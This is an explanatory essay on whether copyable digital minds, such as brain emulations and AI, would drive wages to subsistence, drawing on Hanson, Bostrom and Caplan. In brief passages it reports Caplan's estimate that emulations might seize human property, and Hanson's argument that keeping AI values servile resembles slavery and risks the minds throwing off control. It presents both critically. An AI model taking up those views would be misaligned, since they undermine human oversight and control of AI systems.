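# Malthusian Competition Among Copyable Digital Minds

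## How copying could return incomes to subsistence

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be an AI built from scratch or an emulation (also called an upload, or an "em"), which is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to process signals the way the original does. Since the 1990s, a small group of economists and philosophers has asked what would happen to an economy in which such minds could do most of the work and anyone with spare hardware could copy them. Several concluded that the number of minds would grow until each earned just enough to keep running, and after that it could grow only as fast as the resources that support it. Economists call this a Malthusian equilibrium, after Thomas Robert Malthus, who thought that population growth would always drag the poor back to subsistence.

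*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the best-known version of the argument. It describes emulations that reproduce by exact copying and work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with much of the economics but is far more worried about the outcome. The economic argument doesn't depend on whether digital minds are conscious, though much of the moral argument does.

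Nobody knows when this might start to matter, but researchers have made guesses. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers, forecasters and philosophers about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Many expected fast growth afterwards. The median forecast was that within five years of the first such system, these systems would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably leaned towards people who already take the subject seriously. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) instead estimated the number of systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. He estimated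 that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude.

### What copying changes

Biology limits how fast human populations can grow, largely regardless of income. A couple can have about one child a year, as Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution*, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Training the child for a job adds further cost. Digital minds avoid these limits because a copy of a trained engineer already has the original's skills when it starts running. Bostrom concludes that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

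A copy needs hardware to run on. While idle hardware exists, copying takes about as long as moving a large file. Once the idle hardware is full, the population can grow only as fast as factories build more machines or engineers fit more minds onto each one. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect hardware construction to be quick because firms can keep building hardware as long as its earnings cover the cost of making it.

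According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, the amount of new AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. That is much slower than Bostrom's figure of a doubling every few days, but much faster than any human population grows.

Shiller doubts that hardware will limit the number of digital minds, at least up to 2050, and expects demand to run out first, because people will want only so many virtual friends and secretaries. That seems right for minds that people buy as company, but less so for minds that do paid work, and Shiller allows that such uses may not be tied to the number of humans. If a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody has a reason to make it. The outcome then depends on how the wage changes as copies multiply, which is the question Malthus asked about farm labourers.

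### Malthus's mechanism, and a small model

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus started with a Britain of about seven million people and just enough food to support them. He assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as he believed the American population had, and that British farms could add enough food for another seven million people in the same time, which he considered generous. After 25 years, there would be enough food for all 14 million people. After 50 years, there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million. After 100 years, there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

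Of course the missing 77 million never appear. Malthus explained why in a sequence of steps:

1. Population rises a little ahead of food, so that what fed seven million now has to feed seven and a half or eight.
2. There are more labourers than the work requires. The price of labour falls while the price of food goes up.
3. The poor work harder for the same living, put off marriage and struggle to raise children, until population growth stops.
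4. Cheap labour encourages farmers to break new ground and manure the old, and food catches up.
5. Life becomes tolerable again, people marry, and the cycle restarts.

Malthus's argument requires only that people can multiply faster than whatever supports them, and that they do so whenever they can afford to. It doesn't depend on his poor guess that food production grows by fixed increments.

A small model makes this exact. Suppose that

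Y = A·N^a·X^(1−a)

Here Y is output per year and N is the number of minds at work. X is the quantity of some resource that copying cannot increase, such as land, sunlight or ore. A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output responds to extra minds. The minds are identical and compete for work, so each earns what one more mind would add to output. Differentiating Y with respect to N gives the wage w:

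w = aA(X/N)^(1−a)

As N rises, each mind has less of X to work with, and w falls. Now let c be the yearly cost of running one mind, including the rent on its hardware. While w is above c, whoever makes a copy (its owner, or the mind itself) gains the difference. Copying therefore continues until w = c, which happens when

N = X(aA/c)^(1/(1−a))

Suppose a = 1/2, A = 20, X = 100 and c = 1. With 100 minds at work, the wage is 10, ten times subsistence. With 400 minds it is 5, and with 10,000 it is 1, at which point another copy would no longer pay for itself. If an invention then doubles A, the wage jumps to 2 and copying resumes until there are 40,000 minds and the wage is back at 1. Total output has quadrupled, but minds that live on their wages are no better off. In both cases half of all output goes to labour and half to the owners of X, who can be very rich even when wages are at subsistence.

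This result depends on X being fixed. If X could grow as fast as N, the ratio X/N would never fall and neither would the wage. Economists who model the question more carefully find the same dependence. Trammell and Korinek find that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically and shrink labour's share of income, but that wages might rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a function of the same family, with capital in place of the small model's X, and argues from diminishing returns that human wages could plausibly fall that far.

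Hanson derives falling wages in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* without naming any fixed resource. His equations assume diminishing returns to all inputs combined, and investors create machine workers whenever doing so is profitable, so wages fall with the price of computers. In his example, that price halves every two years and the world economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, yet consumption per machine mind still falls. A machine mind runs on computers, so its cost of living also falls, and it can support itself about as well as before. A human earning the same wage would starve unless he also owned some of the machines.

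### How fast incomes could fall

Income per head depends on a race between two doubling times. If output doubles every T₁ years and population every T₂ years, income per head doubles every T years, where

1/T = 1/T₁ − 1/T₂

In a human economy where output doubles every 20 years and population every 50, this gives 1/20 − 1/50 = 3/100, so people become twice as rich about every 33 years. Now suppose a digital economy in which output doubles every month and population every week. Output is growing at a pace that no human economy has ever approached, and the minds get poorer anyway. Starting from an income of 1,000 times subsistence:

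| Months elapsed | Minds (start = 1) | Output (start = 1) | Income per head (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 99 |
| 2 | 406 | 4 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 8 | 1.0 |

Income per head falls by a factor of about ten each month. A society that started at a thousand times subsistence would reach subsistence in about three months, and one that started at a million times would take about six, so even much greater initial wealth delays the fall only briefly.

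The number of minds can outgrow output like this for a while, even though hardware is itself part of output. When incomes are 1,000 times subsistence, running the whole population takes only a thousandth of what the economy produces, which leaves plenty of room to spend more on minds. By the third month, running costs absorb all output, and from then on the population can double only when output does.

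The inputs to this example are illustrative. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson defends the monthly doubling of output by extrapolating from earlier economic transitions. He argues that growth sped up more than a hundredfold in each, and that another such jump would make output double every month or faster. Two earlier jumps (foraging to farming, and farming to industry) are weak evidence for a forecast. No data support the weekly doubling of minds. Incomes would still fall with slower figures. If the digital population doubled every nine months, roughly the pace at which additions to computing capacity now double, and output kept doubling every 20 years, incomes would fall from 1,000 times subsistence to subsistence in a little under eight years. The new minds would also speed up output, so the fall would take longer.

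### Why the last two centuries were different

The obvious objection is that Malthus predicted permanent poverty just before the largest rise in living standards in history. Output grew faster than he expected, and population grew more slowly. Bostrom (2009) reports that world population was then growing at just over 1% a year, while the world economy had grown by an average of about 3% a year over the previous three decades.

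The biology of pregnancy and childhood held back population growth, as did people in rich countries wanting fewer children than they could support. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, more output led to more people until around 1880, but after that people had fewer children as output rose.

A historian of Rome takes the objection further in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), while conceding that the trap is inescapable given the premises and infinite time. Agrarian populations grew so slowly that something such as a plague, an invasion or a better way of farming usually intervened before they reached the limit. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began and never stalled at a limit. Malthus generalised from the unusual burst of growth at the start of Britain's demographic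 transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones.

This is a good reply to Malthus, but most of it doesn't apply to digital minds. The historian's defence depends on the ceiling being centuries away, which gives invention time to raise it. A population that doubles in weeks or months leaves very little time for that. The other brake, the wish for small families, is a fact about human psychology, and Bostrom's argument in the 2004 paper is the main reason to doubt that it would limit digital populations.

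Bostrom claims that humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an inclination to look after children, which were enough to produce plenty of offspring in the ancestral environment. It did not give most of them a desire for descendants as such. If it had, men would queue up to donate sperm and women to donate eggs, and couples would have as many children as a welfare state could keep alive. Contraception broke the link between the old desires and reproduction, and there has been no time for evolution to restore it. If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct wish for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control, unless a creed of large families spread first. Hanson argues similarly in his blog post *Future Fertility* that evolution would not have favoured low fertility among the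 rich in our ancestors, so nobody should assume that it will last.

For humans, this supports a forecast of the direction of change but not its timing, because biological evolution takes many generations and much could happen in the meantime. Digital minds would need less time because their generations are shorter. Even very widespread reluctance to copy would also protect less than one might expect. If one mind in a million copies itself without limit, can pay for the hardware, and doubles its line every week while all the others abstain, its copies will be as numerous as all the other minds combined after 20 weeks.

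### What subsistence would mean for software

To subsist, a digital mind needs hardware, electricity and upkeep, where a human needs food, shelter and enough health to work. Shulman and Bostrom expect supporting a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body, and note that software need not suffer from bad weather, pollution, disease or ageing. Goods that a digital mind might want beyond this minimum are cheap as well, since a virtual house costs far less than a real one. Subsistence for digital minds would therefore mostly not involve the hunger and cold that the word suggests.

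Digital minds at subsistence could live comfortably and still be insecure. A mind that earns exactly its running cost has no margin, so its wage can drop below that cost overnight when a better version appears. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator could then delete it and immediately run a fully trained replacement, so economic pressure might produce very large numbers of short lives.

This is one reason to keep apart three claims that discussions of the subject tend to run together.

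The discussion so far has been about the economic claim that incomes fall to subsistence. That claim is only about how earnings compare with costs.

Concluding that the resulting lives are bad requires a further argument about what the minds feel and do all day. Even among humans, income is only loosely linked to quality of life. The historian's essay compares two peasants who each get 3,000 calories a day. One has a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other lives in a thatched mud hut and has no pottery. A basic Malthusian analysis treats their societies as the same. The link could be even looser for software, because designers might be able to build minds that enjoy their work, though they might fail or not try, and rich minds could also have bad lives.

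The third claim is that competition wastes the universe's resources, which can be true even if nobody is poor. Bostrom imagines what he calls eudaemonic agents, who keep their consciousness and spend part of their wealth on things worth doing for their own sake. They might keep all their property forever and still end up with a vanishing share of total resources, because agents who care only about expansion claimed everything else first. Bostrom considers that a disaster because of what the lost resources could have supported. The reverse is also possible, since every mind could live at subsistence while nearly all resources went into lives worth living.

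### The conditions for selection

The second and third claims usually rely on the argument that competition will favour the evolution of minds of some unpleasant or empty kind. Natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that their copies or offspring resemble them (inheritance), and that some kinds leave more copies than others because of the traits in which they differ (unequal reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes or bodies, so software could meet them.

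Incomes can fall to subsistence without selection. In the small model, the minds are identical, and copying alone brings the wage down to c. Selection matters when most minds would rather not copy themselves. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, attributes population growth to selection for entities that tend to reproduce more, in a world where new minds draw on a common pool of resources. It adds that the outcome is avoidable if parents have to endow their copies from their own resources.

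Inheritance would be stronger among digital minds than among animals. A child inherits half of each parent's genes and none of their education, whereas an exact copy inherits everything, including what the original has learned. Unequal reproduction also seems likely, since minds would differ in how much they earn and how willing they are to copy themselves. Even a small advantage compounds quickly when generations are short. If one line of copies grows by 1% more per generation than another, its relative size doubles in about 70 generations, which is about 1,750 years if a generation lasts 25 years but 16 months if it lasts a week.

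Variation is the doubtful condition. Bostrom thinks advanced software could nearly eliminate random mutation, because an operator can check a copy against the original several times before running it. But he notes that new kinds of mind could also appear as minds learn and mature. Minds may also add capacities or swap modules with one another, and the combinations can have unpredicted effects. The starting population would be varied anyway. Bostrom is sure that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to make more.

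## The view that subsistence is likely and acceptable

Robin Hanson made a forecast centred on such people ten years before Bostrom's paper. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) assumed that engineers would learn to copy a human brain into a computer before anyone understood intelligence well enough to program it. Human skill would then still be scarce and valuable when it became possible to duplicate it. Hanson concluded that wages would fall a long way, that human values would start to evolve again, and that almost everyone could still be better off. He has held to most of this for three decades, though his reasons for welcoming it have changed.

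### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would start with little besides her skills. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living.

That gives her a reservation wage, the lowest wage at which she would let someone copy her. Let m be the yearly income that makes life worth living by her standards, and suppose the copy must borrow an amount L at interest rate r to buy its brain and body. She agrees if the expected wage w satisfies

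w ≥ m + rL

A gift of starting capital or a liking for her own company would lower the threshold. The loan raises it, and a dislike of extra competition would too.

For example, suppose 1,000 upload lawyers earn $100,000 a year each. Of these, 997 refuse to copy themselves on any terms, but the other three, Ann, Beth and Carl, are willing. Each copy needs a brain and body that cost $10,000, borrowed at 10% interest, so it owes $1,000 a year. To find life worth living, Ann needs another $39,000 a year, Beth $9,000 and Carl $3,000, so their reservation wages are $40,000, $10,000 and $4,000. The wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, as in the small model with a = 1/2.

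| Wage | Lawyers at work | Still willing to copy below this wage |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | Ann, Beth, Carl |
| $40,000 | 6,250 | Beth, Carl |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | Carl |
| $4,000 | 625,000 | nobody |

By the end there are 625 times as many contract lawyers as before, and nearly all are copies of Carl. The 997 who refused to copy themselves have lost their old incomes anyway, because they must match Carl's wage or leave the trade.

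Hanson's argument requires more than one willing upload. There must be enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Carl on his own would have good reason to stop copying himself once the wage fell to just under $10,000, because he would already have undercut Beth. A second person with Carl's tastes would have to compete with him to push the wage down to $4,000. Hanson also expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many to make, so that they can charge enough to recover the cost of training the original, much as software firms do. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that the economics site Econlib printed on the book's release day, he explicitly assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

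Wages would fall faster in some trades than in others. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A million near-identical minds might do badly at creative work, but they could suit contract law, because clients who have dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the next. If no upload has trained for a trade, a lender can pay for a copy to learn it, as long as the wage covers the extra cost.

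In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities once competing emulations come from about 1,000 scanned humans and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Talented workers would no longer earn more for their talent, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

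### Lenders and the evolution of values

Few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages. Hanson accepts that if their values stayed the same, the population explosion would stop well before wages fell that low. But he argues that the population's values would change even if no individual's did. As wages fell, only people like Carl would keep copying themselves, and the typical upload would soon have values that were very rare among the humans who first uploaded.

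Lenders would speed this up. When the wage is $10,000, a copy of Beth can barely pay the interest and live as she thinks tolerable, so any further fall puts the loan at risk. A copy of Carl has $6,000 to spare, so a sensible lender picks him without waiting for bankruptcies to show who can live cheaply. Hanson therefore expects values to evolve faster than they would through blind biological selection. He also raises the possibility that experimenters could drug or even torture a mind, restart it from the same saved state, and repeat until they found something that made it more willing. He doesn't advocate this and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thinks somebody would do it if it worked.

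Hanson argues that because an upload needs money to make a copy, selection in the long run favours the lines of copies that earn the best return on all their spending, whether on new copies, new skills or rest. Lines that are reluctant to copy end up with a shrinking share of wealth, while lines that make copies just for the sake of it grow fast and then go broke. For example, a line that adds 1,000 members who each earn $500 a year less than they cost to run loses half a million dollars a year, and would use up savings of $5 million in ten years.

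This makes his forecast milder than it first sounds. Uploads would keep any consumption that pays for itself in long-term productivity, because a worker too poor to work well is a bad investment. They would give up only the rest, which he calls "frills". A tired lawyer could still take a holiday that restored her ability to work. But uploads would mostly stop having children, since a new adult copy costs far less than raising a child and is useful at once. Hanson thinks the wish for children may be the hardest human value to change, but he expects selection to work against it too. That would be a large loss, and it suggests "frills" covers more of what people care about than the word implies.

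### Ending copies

Hanson expects attitudes to death to change for the same reason. Suppose launching a copy on a venture costs $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. On average the money doubles, but nine copies in ten run out of funds and lose their hardware. Many people would refuse because they would see this as dying. Others might see it as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, since the original survives and only the copy's experiences since it was made are lost. A family that takes thousands of these gambles will almost certainly grow richer than one that refuses them.

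The family as a whole has to be much more careful. If a gamble is equally likely to triple the stake or lose it, a family that stakes everything each time has one chance in 1,024 of lasting ten rounds. A family that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time multiplies its wealth by 1.5 or 0.75, which gives long-run growth of about 6% a round. Staking a quarter maximises the average logarithm of wealth in this gamble, and Hanson says in a footnote that evolution should favour values roughly logarithmic in the returns from short independent periods. So selection would produce minds that worry little about losing one copy but are very cautious about risks to the whole family.

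In *The Age of Em* (2016), short-lived copies are part of ordinary work, not just the occasional risky venture. Most emulations at any moment are "spurs", copies that split off to do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson expects spurs to see ending as a question of whether to remember the afternoon, where a human would see it as a question of whether to die. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the worker would have learned is lost. Retirement is cheap because the cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so a mind slowed a thousandfold costs about a thousandth as much. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes less gentle endings, in which emulations that can no longer earn their keep disappear "either by choice or otherwise".

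*Ems Like Alters?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares copies to the "alters" of a person with multiple personalities. Alters seem to have beliefs, memories and feelings of their own, he argues, yet the public has long accepted that clinicians try to get rid of them. He thinks people care less about lives that are cheap to create, and that families of copies would adopt whatever attitude to ending copies made the family most productive. The prediction that people would accept ending copies is plausible, but it gives no reason to think the practice would be right. Hanson's own list of things that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted includes genocide and mass slavery.

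### Why he thinks the outcome acceptable

Hanson's moral case starts with the upload's own choice. If she makes many poor copies of herself, she shows that she prefers them to one rich copy, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. In *The Age of Em* he adds that her copies would feel more grateful to exist than humans do, because they would remember making that choice. They would spend at least half their waking hours at work, and their leisure in beautiful virtual places without hunger, illness or pain. He expects most of them to find this a good life, partly because productive people tend to be happier. Whether a huge number of such lives would make the world better is a separate question in population ethics.

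The argument from choice is strongest where the upload controls the copying. Hanson admits that uploads won't always have this control, since pirates who steal a single copy might make millions more and torture them into working. Even without piracy, lenders will have sought out the people who accept the worst terms. Carl may sincerely love his life at $4,000 a year, but a population selected for its readiness to accept such terms will report high satisfaction whether its members are unusually happy or just unusually undemanding.

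An upload economy produces more in total, so in principle the gains could leave everyone better off. If a human's wealth is 80% future wages and 20% shares in companies, including companies that lend to uploads, she can lose all her wages and still break even once her shares have risen fivefold. If output doubled every month, as Hanson forecasts, shares that kept pace with it would do that in about ten weeks. After that she could stop working and keep getting richer. She could also upload, decline to make copies, and live more or less forever on her investments.

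Hanson recognizes that a person without shares gets nothing from this. He says the result depends on laws that let lenders collect from uploads, on financial markets that let people trade part of their future wages for other assets, and on people actually doing so. If politicians had to act, he would rather they taxed copying and compensated the losers than banned it, though he points out that such a tax, counted per mind, would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also argues against delaying uploads, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The first uploads could then fill more of the economy before others arrived, making the change more sudden and more unequal.

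Would the owners keep their property? The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's who reviewed the book in 2016, doubts it. Emulations run so fast that one human year contains millennia of their history. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own, and there were 100 generations in a human year, the chance of it happening within the year would be

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

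Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answers that he offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would fare as retirees do now, protected by laws and institutions on which the emulations also depend. He adds that he can say little about what happens after the em era, which might last only a year or two. The promise of rich human owners therefore covers a very short period by human standards. Caplan, in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, complains that Hanson praises his scenario but, when someone challenges the praise, says he was only forecasting.

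### The dream time

The forecast reflects a view of history in which living standards like today's are a brief exception. Hanson, in the *Introduction* and opening chapters of the book, calls the present a "dreamtime". Like Bostrom, he treats low fertility as a sign that evolution hasn't caught up with modern life, and he adds that cultures haven't either. He also thinks that people have few defences against mass-produced food, drugs and entertainment, that they spend heavily on showing off in ways that once won allies but now mostly don't, and that their wealth protects them from the consequences.

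He gives a physical reason why this can't last. If the growth rates of the past century continued for a million years, he says, output would rise by a factor of 10^3000, which seems impossible in a universe like ours. (At 3% a year the factor would be even larger, about 10^12,800.) Growth and useful invention must therefore nearly stop at some point, and conditions would then hardly change for an immense time, long enough for evolution to catch up. Unless one or more governments control reproduction everywhere, he expects population to rise until living standards are close to subsistence, as they have been for almost all animals, and for almost all humans until about 200 years ago. On this view, emulations would hasten a return to subsistence that was coming anyway.

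The argument is fairly strong for the very distant future but much weaker for the next century, when Hanson himself only "weakly" expects a move in that direction. It also has little bearing on whether subsistence is good. Caplan asks whether middle-class parents would feel better about a child destined for subsistence wages if they heard that nearly every animal in history had the same fate. Hanson replies that he said the fact was worth remembering, not that people shouldn't worry. He thinks people today exaggerate how wretched foragers and farmers were, but he also says it can be good to be rich.

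### Caplan's docile copies

Caplan's most damaging objection is that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson himself says that most emulations will descend from about 1,000 people, chosen from billions for their suitability. Yet most of his book describes the friendships, rituals, romances and politics of emulations, because he reasons that copies of humans will behave as humans do. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) calls it silly to discuss the love lives of such robot-like creatures.

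He also expects them to be slaves. Most people wouldn't regard an emulation as human, so the law wouldn't either, and humans would control the first copies. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat emulations worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in a video game.

Hanson replies that robot-like people are not very productive. The blogger Scott Alexander had imagined workers drugged and altered until they thought only about their tasks. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that workers who take breaks get more done, apparently for reasons other than motivation, and that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help to build those. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson allows that emulations might be somewhat more submissive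 and hard-working than people now, but says both traits have already varied a great deal. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and workers in rich countries today accept far more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. People still understand the past by analogy with the present, and he thinks the same method should work for emulations.

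Caplan and Hanson tried to settle the matter by checking pages at random. Caplan had guessed that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if he was right about docility. After going through 23 quotations from five pages, he lowered the figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four quotations as misreadings, quibbles or cases where Caplan had reached no verdict, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots. Hanson asked him to name any real workers who were both robot-like and exceptionally productive. The exercise measured how often Caplan disagreed with Hanson rather than how often Hanson was wrong, but it showed how much of the social detail depends on this single assumption.

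They also disagreed about whether threats would make emulations more productive. Hanson says that threats of pain help only with routine physical labour, and that the few hundred most productive people alive, his best analogy for emulations, work for other reasons. Caplan answers that research on motivation studies workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built the bomb quickly under threat of death. Caplan adds that a slave-owner who can't tell what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people who were doing their best, which is wasteful. An owner of a thousand copies of one well-studied mind would know almost exactly what it can do, so threats would be less wasteful.

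Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, reports that he read up on the economics of slavery and found no support for the claim that all emulations would be slaves, let alone slaves without human personalities. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some statements in that review are wrong and others are open to dispute. Hanson has two better arguments. One is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either trust that their emulations will be treated decently or be killed against their will. The other is that owning a worker yields almost no profit when wages barely exceed the cost of hardware.

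That second argument holds once wages have fallen, but Caplan is worried about the early days, when laws and habits would form and a copy might earn 25 times its running cost. Neither he nor Hanson has much evidence about minds that can be copied and restarted at will. Caplan's objection undermines Hanson's picture of recognisably human lives, and with it much of the moral case, because a slave's copies have not chosen anything. But the forecast of subsistence is unaffected, since an owner who ignores a mind's wishes can ignore its reservation wage too, and will keep making copies until the last one earns only just enough to pay for its hardware.

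### The case against servile minds

In recent years Hanson has begun to argue that humanity needs Malthusian competition. He worries about cultural drift, in which norms and values change without anything weeding out the harmful changes. For most of history there were many separate cultures, and those with bad norms often succumbed to famine, disease or war. Now there are few distinct cultures, wealth protects them from their mistakes, and their norms change quickly. He blames drift for falling fertility, and expects a shrinking population to halt innovation for a long time. In an Overcoming Bias post revisiting his original essay on the dream time, he writes that he had noticed the weaker selection but missed the faster change within cultures, and hadn't thought much about how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

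Digital minds could provide that selection. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he reasons that their wages would soon fall to subsistence if regulation allows. Poverty and conflict could then eliminate badly adapted cultures, as they did centuries ago. This is a large change from 1994, when he treated low wages as a drawback that the copies would willingly accept.

He argues that this solution would work only if digital minds were free to form their own cultures. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he attacks proposals to keep them servile and their values close to those of present-day humans, which he says look "a lot like slavery". Servile minds would share the problems of human culture, and he fears what would happen to humans if the minds eventually threw off control. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work. Part of this concern goes back to his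 first paper, where he warned against treating uploads as property. Short people don't rise up and kill tall people, he wrote, because the two groups live and work together, whereas segregated classes and neighbouring nations have often fought. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that too much affection for AIs could also block the solution, if people gave them so many protections that competition no longer affected them.

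Hanson's case for this remedy has two problems. First, competition selects cultures for their ability to survive, and he concedes in *The Age of Em* that adaptive behaviour can make life as a whole worse. Harsh selection among fast-changing minds is therefore a risky way to rescue things people value about civilisation. Second, he finds it inexplicable that anyone would expect free digital minds to exterminate humans, but his own book offered only a reasonable hope that they wouldn't. He isn't wholly committed to the remedy, and says in another Overcoming Bias post that the most promising fixes would replace accidental selection of cultures with deliberate steering.

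### From emulations to AI

In 1994 Hanson said the upload era would end when human-level AI became cheap enough to compete, or when people learned to redesign their own minds, and that many of his conclusions might not apply after that. In 2016 he still expected AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. Human-level AI now looks likely to arrive first, since nobody has emulated a human brain and AI systems built from scratch already do a good deal of skilled work.

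The argument about wages applies almost unchanged to AI systems that did not begin as scans, because it requires only that workers are cheap to copy and that somebody profits from copying them. It may even become simpler, since a company that owns an AI system need not look for a Carl. The income would go to different people, though. An upload in Hanson's story earns her own wage and pays interest on a loan, while in the same 1994 paper he likened having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself.

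Hanson's account of values applies less well to AIs that aren't copied from brains. His emulations start out human and stay recognisable because nobody understands brains well enough to change them much, so he can use evidence about breaks, daydreaming and office romance. A designer who isn't working from a brain may find ways to get the benefits of rest or curiosity without anything that resembles them in people. In recent posts, Hanson relies instead on the idea that AIs made "in our image" would take their norms and values from human culture, much as children do. They might then start with human values, but competition could change those values more easily if their makers can also edit them. Caplan would say the difference hardly matters, because he expects selection to make even emulations robot-like.

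Of the reasons for accepting subsistence, consent is weakened most if companies can build minds to want the job. A human who agrees to be copied had a life and preferences before anybody wanted to hire her, so her agreement is some evidence of whether the life on offer is a good one. The willingness of a mind built to want the job is mainly evidence that the company built it as intended.

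## The view that competition would strip away what makes life worthwhile

A mind built to want its job still wants something, and may enjoy getting it. Nick Bostrom fears that competition could remove even that. In the 2004 paper that introduced eudaemonic agents, he describes two futures in which minds grow ever more capable while everything worth caring about disappears. He doesn't claim that either will happen, but uses them to undermine what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*. This view holds that further change will probably be for the better, because evolution has led from mindless cells to people, and history from poverty to comfort.

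Bostrom thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it appears, before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets would all look back on an unbroken run of success, just as people on Earth do, so people can't infer from Earth's history that such success is likely. Even if progress was nearly inevitable up to now, its causes may not last. Consciousness and play presumably helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but digital minds would live under very different conditions.

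### Minds that outsource themselves

The first future begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists gradually learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to parts of other minds. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earns more, which encourages everyone to standardise. One upload realises she needs arithmetic only for her accounts, so she gives up her own ability and buys time on an arithmetic module. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan her goals and manage her affairs. Uploads who would rather do their own thinking may enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

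Each step saves money, and nobody decides to abolish people. But the society at the end may contain only single modules, vast colonies of modules, and perhaps some minds as complex as a human's but with quite alien designs. Bostrom compares the colonies to corporations and nation states, which most people assume have no consciousness beyond that of their members. People value a company for what it does for somebody, and close it without regret when it stops being useful to anyone. He compares the modules to the patch of brain that a surgeon removes to treat epilepsy, since nobody thinks the surgeon has harmed the patch. A society made up entirely of such things might be rich and brilliant, with nobody there to benefit. Bostrom has no objection to minds that run on silicon, but he thinks it would be a disaster if none of the minds in this society were conscious.

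For this to happen, mental abilities must be separable enough to trade, renting them must cost less than keeping them, and the resulting combinations must lack consciousness. Competition must also be strong enough for the cheaper design to take over. The condition about cost is crucial because it amounts to the claim that a human-like mind is not the most efficient design.

Bostrom admits that this could be false. A mind's mathematics, language and executive modules may have to fit each other so closely that modules from different minds hardly work together. In a footnote he cites economists' work on the size of firms, including a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase, who argued that a firm does for itself whatever would cost more to arrange through the market. An upload would face the same calculation. Suppose her own arithmetic module costs $10 a day to run and a rented one costs $2. Renting saves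 her $3 a day if translating between her mind and the rented module costs $5, but loses her $1 a day if translation costs $9.

He doubts that the human design would stay the best because brains evolved under limits that software escapes. Nobody can copy a skill from one brain to another, or link two brains except through slow channels such as speech. Once engineers can copy skills between minds, link minds through faster channels, and build designs that neurons could never implement, it would be a surprising coincidence if the human design were still the best. This is a good argument that minds would change, but it gives no reason to think that the better designs would be unconscious, which the scenario also requires.

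### All work and no fun

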